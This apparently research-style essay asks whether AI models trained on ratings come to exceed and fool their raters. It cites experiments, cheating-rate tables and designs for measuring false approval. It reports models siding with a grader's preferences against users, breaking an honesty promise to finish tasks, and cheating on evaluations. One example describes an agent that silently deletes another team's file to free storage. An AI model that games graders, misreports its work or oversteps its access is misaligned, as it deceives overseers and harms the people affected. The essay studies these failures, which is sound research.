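The difference *R*₁ − *R*₂ measures how strongly the model's behavior follows the grader's preference, where *R*₁ is how often the first copy shows the behavior that the grader prefers according to that copy's documents, and *R*₂ is how often the second copy shows the same behavior. Telling the model only about the grader would not have been enough, because it might have inferred that users wanted the same thing. Stating the preference in the prompt might have revealed that the model was being tested.

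In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work. An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, a difference of 16 percentage points. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, a difference of 78 points.

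The researchers also tested harmless preferences about programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users and OpenAI's leadership. A general improvement in using the documents is unlikely to explain this, because the differences changed comparatively little across versions when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users against leadership.

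This trend suggests that errors in the grader would do more harm as training continued, because later versions of the model would be more likely to follow them. Developers would not see this problem in ordinary test results as long as the grader's preferences matched their own. The trend does not measure divergence, since a model that gives more weight to an accurate grader's judgment may do better work.

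The rise fits the gradual-gap account, in which the problem begins early, but it isn't evidence that the capability gap caused the rise, because later versions had also spent longer learning from graders. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared an open OpenAI model with a copy that had been trained to cheat on tests. The copy's average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. Practice at pleasing a grader can evidently have a large effect by itself. The o3 results also come from versions without safety training, so the released model may have behaved differently.

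### Cheating rates across models

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat while doing ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
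|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report this. A user who checked only the free space would have given the agent a good rating.

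Cheating clearly does not rise in step with capability. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest public models and cheated least, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, from an older generation, cheated far more than the two Gemini 4 models. This counts against any theory that capability alone determines how much a model exploits its graders. Small differences in score matter less because the score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%.

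Other tests of slightly older models found less variation. The UK's AI Security Institute gave models cybersecurity tasks that required finding a hidden piece of text without breaking set rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists attempted cheating in 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. With 475 runs per model, chance could easily account for the differences among the three OpenAI models. Asking the models afterward helped little, because the institute found that they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

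The low rates for the GPT-6.2 models are more striking given a METR evaluation that Højmark and colleagues cite. In it, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. The tests differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but OpenAI probably did something between these generations that reduced cheating.

Comparisons between released models can't isolate the effect of a model surpassing its rater, because a developer may also change the training data, the graders, the safeguards and the amount of reinforcement learning from one release to the next. Suppose greater capability alone would have raised a model's cheating rate from 10% to 15%, but new training against cheating removed two thirds of the cheating. The observed rate would fall from 10% to 5%. It would fall by the same amount if capability had no effect and the new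 training removed half of the cheating.

Measured cheating rates can also fall because testers miss more of the cheating. If testers catch 90% of an older model's cheating and only 30% of a newer one's, a true increase from 10% to 20% will look like a decrease from 9% to 6%. Nothing in Gray Swan's results indicates that this happened, but a threshold theorist would expect it eventually, because whoever decides what counts as cheating is also a rater. Low rates are most convincing for actions that leave an independent trace, such as a deleted file.

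### Raters are changing too

AI is also changing what raters can do. References helped the physicians with very hard cases, and a good AI assistant might help them further. The critic models in Kenton and colleagues and the model reviews in King and Worthington suggest how models could help raters find errors they would otherwise miss.

People who rely on AI help may also lose some of their own skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centers that had started using AI to detect growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the centers introduced AI to 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the decline.

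A rater with an assistant can lose skill and still catch more errors than they once did alone. Suppose a rater catches 60% of errors alone, an assistant catches 80%, and their misses are independent. Together they miss 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%. If the share the rater catches alone falls to 30%, the two together miss 14%. That is still far less than the 40% the rater once missed alone, so a developer would have good reason to keep the assistant.

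The lost skill matters more if the policy learns to get errors past the assistant. If the assistant then catches only 20% of errors, a skilled rater using it misses 32% of them and a less skilled rater using it misses 56%. A developer who had tested raters only with their assistant, and only on ordinary outputs, would have seen the false approval rate rise from 8% to 14% and might have considered the increase minor.

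## Which observations would settle the question

The experiments with model judges did not include policies much better than their judges. A decisive test would use policies from well below one rater's level to well above it, train them all on that rater's approvals, and keep an answer key out of reach of both the rater and the training. The steps would be:

1. Choose a task with an answer key, on which the rater and the policies can attempt the same questions.
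2. Measure the rater before any training: its own score, the share of wrong outputs it approves and the share of right outputs it rejects.
3. Write down what each account predicts.
4. Take at least five policies whose scores run from far below the rater's to far above it. Train each on the rater's approvals, with the same problems and the same amount of optimization.
5. Train a copy of each policy on the answer key instead.
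6. At regular checkpoints, record the approval rate, the share of right answers and the false approval rate.

Lyu and colleagues did part of this with small models. They recorded their predictions before training and scored outputs with a checker that the policy had no access to.

Step 2 needs more than a single false approval rate. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed a model's scores for teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately falsified. The experts caught 44% of the false scores and objected to 10% of the correct ones. If everything they missed counts as approved, *f* is 56% and *g* is 10%, so their approval carried some information but not much. They caught 29% of the errors when a score was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. A policy's false approval rate would therefore rise if its mistakes became smaller, even if it had learned no new way to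 fool people. The experts also rarely acted on their doubts. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the model's score was false and in 17% where it was correct. Since training would use only the ratings, step 2 has to measure false approval from the ratings too.

Step 5 is easy to leave out, but without it experimenters could blame ratings for something they did not cause. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models grade one another's solutions, with no training against the graders. One grader, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, approved 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions from a weak model and 83% of those from a strong one. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong ones carried an early mistake consistently through to the end. Only comparing the policies trained on approvals with the copies trained on the key can show what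 the ratings added.

"The same amount of optimization" in step 4 is also ambiguous, because 100 training steps can change one policy much more than another. The safest course is to record both the number of steps and the KL divergence from the starting policy, and to check that the conclusion holds for both. Experimenters should also keep training after false approvals start to rise, because in 33 of Wang's 42 runs the judge was being fooled substantially before the policy's accuracy on its training problems peaked. If the raters are people, they will learn to recognize patterns in the policy's responses, so some of the ratings at each checkpoint should come from people who have not seen its responses before.

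### What each account predicts

This test has to use the generation crossing, where the policy's score equals the rater's. At the evaluation crossing, the false approval rate has by definition risen to about 1 − *g*, so a high rate there would confirm nothing. The predictions below are for the false approval rate after training, with the rater held fixed.

| Account | Well below the crossing | At the crossing | Well above it | What would count against it |
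|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Close to its level before training | Starting to climb steeply | High | A large rise well below the crossing, or none well above it |
| Gradual gap | Low, but higher for each stronger policy | Higher, with no break | Higher still | The same rate for every policy, or a jump between two nearly equal policies |
| Rater skill | Whatever the rater's skill allows | The same | The same | A clear change from one policy to another |
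| Genuine improvement | Any level | May rise | May rise, while wrong answers become rarer by a larger factor | A growing share of all answers that are both wrong and approved |

A rising false approval rate would not by itself refute the genuine-improvement account, because approved errors can become rarer even as the rate rises. If both happened, the gradual-gap and genuine-improvement accounts would each be partly right. A developer deciding whether to keep training on ratings would care mostly about how common approved errors were, unless the remaining ones were much more harmful.

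Supporters of the threshold account also have to state in step 3 how far above the crossing a policy must be before a low false approval rate counts as evidence against it.

### Changing one strength at a time

If an experiment strengthens the policy and weakens the rater at the same time, researchers can't tell which change mattered. For example, a weak policy and a weak rater might each have an Elo skill of 1,200, and a strong policy and a strong rater 1,400 each. If only the gap in skill between policy and rater matters, the Elo formula gives the false approval rates in the first two rows. The last two rows show the case where only the rater's skill matters.

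| | Weak policy | Strong policy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the gap matters: strong rater | 24% | 50% |
| Only the gap matters: weak rater | 50% | 76% |
| Only the rater matters: strong rater | 24% | 24% |
| Only the rater matters: weak rater | 76% | 76% |

Pairing a strong rater with a weak policy, and a weak rater with a strong policy, gives rates of 24% and 76% whether the rates depend on the gap in ability between rater and policy or on the rater alone. Pairing strong with strong and weak with weak distinguishes the two possibilities, because both rates will be 50% if the gap matters, but 24% and 76% if only the rater does. Wang's crossed design applied this logic where the judge was more capable than the policy, and sandwiching can vary the human rater by recruiting people with different expertise.

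Zhou and colleagues' grid, in which every model serves as both solver and grader, is the fullest published version. For nearly every grader, and in three subject areas, false approvals rose as the solver got stronger. Models that were better at solving problems were also better graders on average. These results count against looking only at the rater or only at the policy. But the grid does not directly measure divergence during training, since no solver in it was trained to please a grader.

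Adding a second rater also tests whether a threshold depends on the rater. If false approvals start to climb steeply at a policy skill of 1,200 with the weak rater and 1,400 with the strong one, the threshold moves with the rater, as the theory requires. If they start to climb at 1,300 with both, the policy has probably found a trick that works on anyone, as the robot did when its arm became long enough to reach its dustbin.

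### Real bends and bends made by the scale

A curve can seem to bend only because of the units on its axes. Suppose three policies less capable than their raters have false approval rates of 1%, 3% and 9%, and a fourth, more capable than its raters, has a rate of 24%, with equal steps of capability between them. The last rise is by far the largest in percentage points and could be mistaken for a threshold. In log-odds, ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)), the four rates are −4.6, −3.5, −2.3 and −1.2, which is nearly a straight line. A developer who had drawn that line through the first three points would have predicted the fourth.

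Log-odds are a reasonable choice because the Elo formula behind the gradual-gap account becomes a straight line on that scale. If the fourth rate had been 60%, or 0.4 in log-odds, the line would have predicted it badly. For judging early evidence, the useful definition of a real bend is that a rule researchers fitted to policies below the crossing, and published before testing the rest, fails above it.

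The capability axis can mislead in the same way. On easy mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues found that a grader's accuracy rose steadily with its own ability to solve problems until that ability reached about 90%, and then much faster. At least part of this bend may come from measuring ability in percentages, because going from 90% to 95% halves a model's errors and is as large a step in log-odds as going from 50% to 68%. The relationship was close to linear on medium-difficulty problems, and extra ability helped little on hard ones. Averaged over all problems, the relationship was again roughly linear, so pooling easy and hard problems can also hide a bend.

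Rescaling the capability axis can straighten any curve that rises throughout, but it can't remove a flat section. If three policies of increasing capability had the same false approval rate and the next two had much higher rates, that would therefore be good evidence of a threshold, provided the flat section is real. Rater carelessness alone can produce one. If people approve 2% of wrong answers by clicking the wrong button, true rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10% will show up as 2.1%, 3.0% and 11.8%, so a tenfold rise at each step will look like a plateau followed by a bend. Experimenters can estimate the rate of these accidental approvals by including answers that no attentive person would approve.

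### How many wrong outputs the test needs

To find out whether the false approval rate has risen from *f*₁ to *f*₂, the number of wrong outputs needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*f*₁(1 − *f*₁) + *f*₂(1 − *f*₂)] / (*f*₂ − *f*₁)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise from 10% to 15%, *n* is (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680.

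Only wrong outputs count towards this number, and better policies produce fewer of them.

| Share of the policy's answers that are right | Outputs needed to obtain 680 wrong ones |
|---|---|
| 70% | 2,270 |
| 90% | 6,800 |
| 95% | 13,600 |
| 99% | 68,000 |

The test therefore becomes harder to run where the theories' predictions differ most. At 95% accuracy and three minutes per output, rating one group would take 680 hours. The experimenters could cut the work by nine tenths by using the answer key to select the 680 wrong outputs and an equal number of right ones. But raters will probably look harder when half the answers are wrong than when one in twenty is, so the measured rate of missed errors would be lower than the rate in ordinary use.

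The formula also assumes independent outputs. If the 680 wrong outputs include four for each question, and verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.2, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2, to about 1,090. Finding a bend takes more data than finding a rise. The experimenters would need about 1,800 wrong outputs at each of three equally spaced levels to distinguish rates of 10%, 10% and 15% from a straight line through 10%, 12.5% and 15%.

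Detecting a large change takes far fewer wrong solutions. About a dozen per group would usually reveal one as big as the rise from 32% to 83% that Zhou and colleagues measured. A small study that finds no change has therefore ruled out a collapse in the rater's judgment, but it may easily have missed the start of a gradual decline.

### Following one field

The full experiment is expensive, but researchers can get part of the answer from work that people already grade, for instance by following one field while models overtake its experts.

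First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, comes close. It gives AI systems research problems whose solutions have never been public. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the June 2026 round, in which 30 specialists refereed 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that needed only minor revisions or none. The referees often found that a solution covered routine steps in great detail and the hardest one only briefly, which is where a tired referee is most likely to miss something.

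But a series like this cannot easily show a crossing. The organizers tested candidate problems on current models and excluded any that those models could solve. If later rounds do the same, the problems will get harder as models improve, and the pass rate could stay level even as models overtake everyone. The grading can also change. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the third round, in October, used new problems and gave negative scores for incorrect solutions, so pooling its results with the second round's would be misleading.

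The samples are also very small. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test for automatic graders from the second round and kept 16 proofs, of which 13 were flawed. At that rate, collecting 680 wrong proofs would take about 52 rounds. An unpublished solution also can't serve as an answer key for a proof that takes another route, so the experiment would have to treat the referees' judgment as the truth, even though that judgment is what it needs to test.

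### Regrading old work with better raters

A developer can save outputs with their original ratings and have better raters regrade them years later. This requires no new training, and it could show that models had already surpassed their raters before anyone could tell.

Sometimes a second assessment soon follows the first. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company at first thought its model's proof for one problem in the February round was probably correct. Within a week of publishing the proof, after outside mathematicians had examined it, OpenAI concluded that it was wrong.

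Larger regrading projects have so far dealt mostly with human work. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written by experts and vetted by other experts. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version followed in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. Careful experts had approved the flawed problems, and no AI model had been trained to win their approval.

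For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues translated the main theorems of 50 papers into the language of the proof checker Lean and reviewed every translation by hand. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for mistakes. The models found errors in 11 translations that had passed the human review. In seven other cases, the published theorem was false as printed, usually because it left out a trivial assumption.

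Of the 50 translations, 11 (22%) were both wrong and approved. The false approval rate is a different figure because it also depends on how many wrong translations the reviewers caught and fixed beforehand, so a regrading project has to keep a record of rejected work too.

Even a better rater can misjudge the models it grades. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 grade translations of university mathematics into Lean by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It accepted 83% from each, but a second review classified only 4 of its 54 rejections as real translation errors. For most of the weaker systems in the study, at least 78% of rejections had been real errors.

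The older judge had not necessarily become worse. If a judge approves 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, 95% of its rejections are justified when a policy gets 30% of answers right, but only 14% are when the policy gets 98% right. Zhang and colleagues give much the same explanation. Their second review is weakened by the fact that Claude Opus 5.5 took part in it and was also one of the two translators. A review of rejected translations also doesn't show how many wrong ones GPT-5.2 had accepted.

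### Waiting for outcomes

Later outcomes can show whether a diagnosis or forecast was right, without relying on another rater. People rate a forecast today, and next year they learn what happened. A policy trained on today's ratings cannot influence this check by writing more persuasively.

The drawback is that an answer can take years. She and Wang (2026), in *KAPPA*, discuss a paper on a widely used statistical method whose authors posted a correction seven years after the paper itself. After the same delay, an answer that reached a developer in December 2026 would be about a model from 2019, such as GPT-2. Waiting is practical for questions that resolve within weeks, but those may not be the questions on which people find it hardest to judge a model.

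Outcomes are also noisy. Forecasts of 70% should fail three times in ten, so one failure is weak evidence of a bad forecast. Researchers need about 350 resolved forecasts from each of two models to distinguish one whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time from one whose come true 60% of the time.

In medicine, the more serious danger is that doctors check the outcome only when they already doubt the diagnosis. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong diagnoses and doctors approve 20 of them. If the doctors order biopsies only for the 80 they distrust, the records will show 80 errors, all caught, and a false approval rate of zero. The study therefore has to follow up a random sample of the diagnoses that doctors approved.

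### People first, a proof checker afterward

Mathematics allows a quicker version. People grade written proofs, and afterward someone translates the proofs into Lean to find out which ones were sound.

She and Wang built a set of AI agents that does the second part, and tested it on the original versions of three published statistics papers that referees had accepted and that were later publicly corrected. Without access to the corrections, the agents found the known error in every paper, at the step identified in the correction. One paper had called a result a direct consequence of a theorem, but a condition of the theorem failed for some of the cases the result covered. In two of the three papers, the theorem was still true and only its proof was wrong.

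The method works, at least on errors that someone has already found. It doesn't yet give a false approval rate for referees, because She and Wang chose papers they knew were faulty. Estimating that rate would take a random sample of submissions, including those that referees rejected.

Lean can also pass a proof that is wrong on paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a GPT-6 model a short algebra proof with a false factorization and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The model wrote a correct proof instead, and Lean accepted it. A similar mismatch occurs in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where an estimate in the written version uses four extra derivatives but the corresponding Lean theorem needs five. The theorem that Lean checked is true, but the check does not show that every line of the paper is correct.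 In a test of raters, a silent repair like the one in the algebra proof would make a rater's approval of a flawed proof look justified. She and Wang guard against this by making the agents follow the paper's own argument and report any step that fails.

The opposite mistake, rejecting a sound step, also happens. In *LeanPRM* (2026), reviewers checked a sample of steps that Lean had rejected because of problems with the translation. They judged 77% to 93% of these steps mathematically sound, depending on the type of failure.

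People's objections need checking too. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI had announced and formalized in Lean, and ended with no confirmed error in a main result. One reviewer had reported what looked like a real mistake, but software had dropped a bar over a symbol while extracting text from the PDF. Experimenters who accepted that report unchecked would have credited the reviewer with catching an error that didn't exist.

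### Small errors in the key

A few mistakes in an answer key can make a rater's false approval rate appear to rise as policies improve, even if the true rate is constant. Suppose a rater approves 15% of wrong outputs and 90% of right ones, whatever the policy, and the key marks 1% of right outputs as wrong. If a policy gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, the key marks 9.5 right outputs as wrong, along with the 50 that are wrong. The rater approves about 8.6 of those 9.5 and 7.5 of those 50, so the measured false approval rate is 16 out of 59.5, or 27%. The same calculation gives 17% for a policy that is right 70% of the time and 52% for one that is right 99% of the time.

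The true rate of false approvals is 15% in all three cases. A researcher who trusted the key would see the measured rate triple as the policy improved, and might well conclude that the policy had surpassed its rater.

The remedy is to recheck the outputs that the rater approved and the key marked wrong. Wang checked 300 of these from runs where the answer format had drifted, and found that the scoring program had misread 17 correct answers. That task was simple and had numerical answers, but for FrontierMath, where two in five of the original problems contained errors, rechecking would have been a research project. Rechecking only this group would also miss wrong outputs that the key had marked right, so a random sample of the remaining outputs needs rechecking too.

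### Tasks without an answer key

All of these designs depend on tasks with an answer key, but the people who worry most about ratings are thinking of tasks for which nobody has one, such as judging a research plan or a business strategy. A policy that answers mathematics questions can often win approval by being right. Where quality is a matter of judgment, being right may raise ratings less and the rater's tastes may count for more, so the curve could bend earlier, or not at all.

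Experts' opinions can't simply replace the key. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) describe a method for deciding which of an AI system's answers a company can release without review. Experts grade a sample, and a statistical test limits the error rate among released answers. If the experts check 59 released answers and find no errors, a true error rate of 5% or more is unlikely, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%. Cho and Sun treat the experts' verdict as the definition of quality, which is sensible when the system is taking over routine work that those experts already do. But if the experts miss half of the errors in the answers they check, the same result only makes an error rate of 10% or more unlikely, and once they can no longer recognize errors, it doesn't limit the error rate at all.

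Researchers can narrow the gap between tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are not by running the test on a series of tasks whose correct answers are progressively harder to establish. They might start with numerical answers, then move to written proofs, software that other programmers have to maintain for a year, and forecasts. Before each new task, they would use results from the earlier ones to predict how often raters will approve faulty work from models that surpass them. If those predictions kept succeeding, researchers would have more reason to trust a similar prediction about business advice. If the predictions failed as soon as the answers stopped being numbers, years of good results from mathematics would be weak evidence about the ratings people give to research plans.
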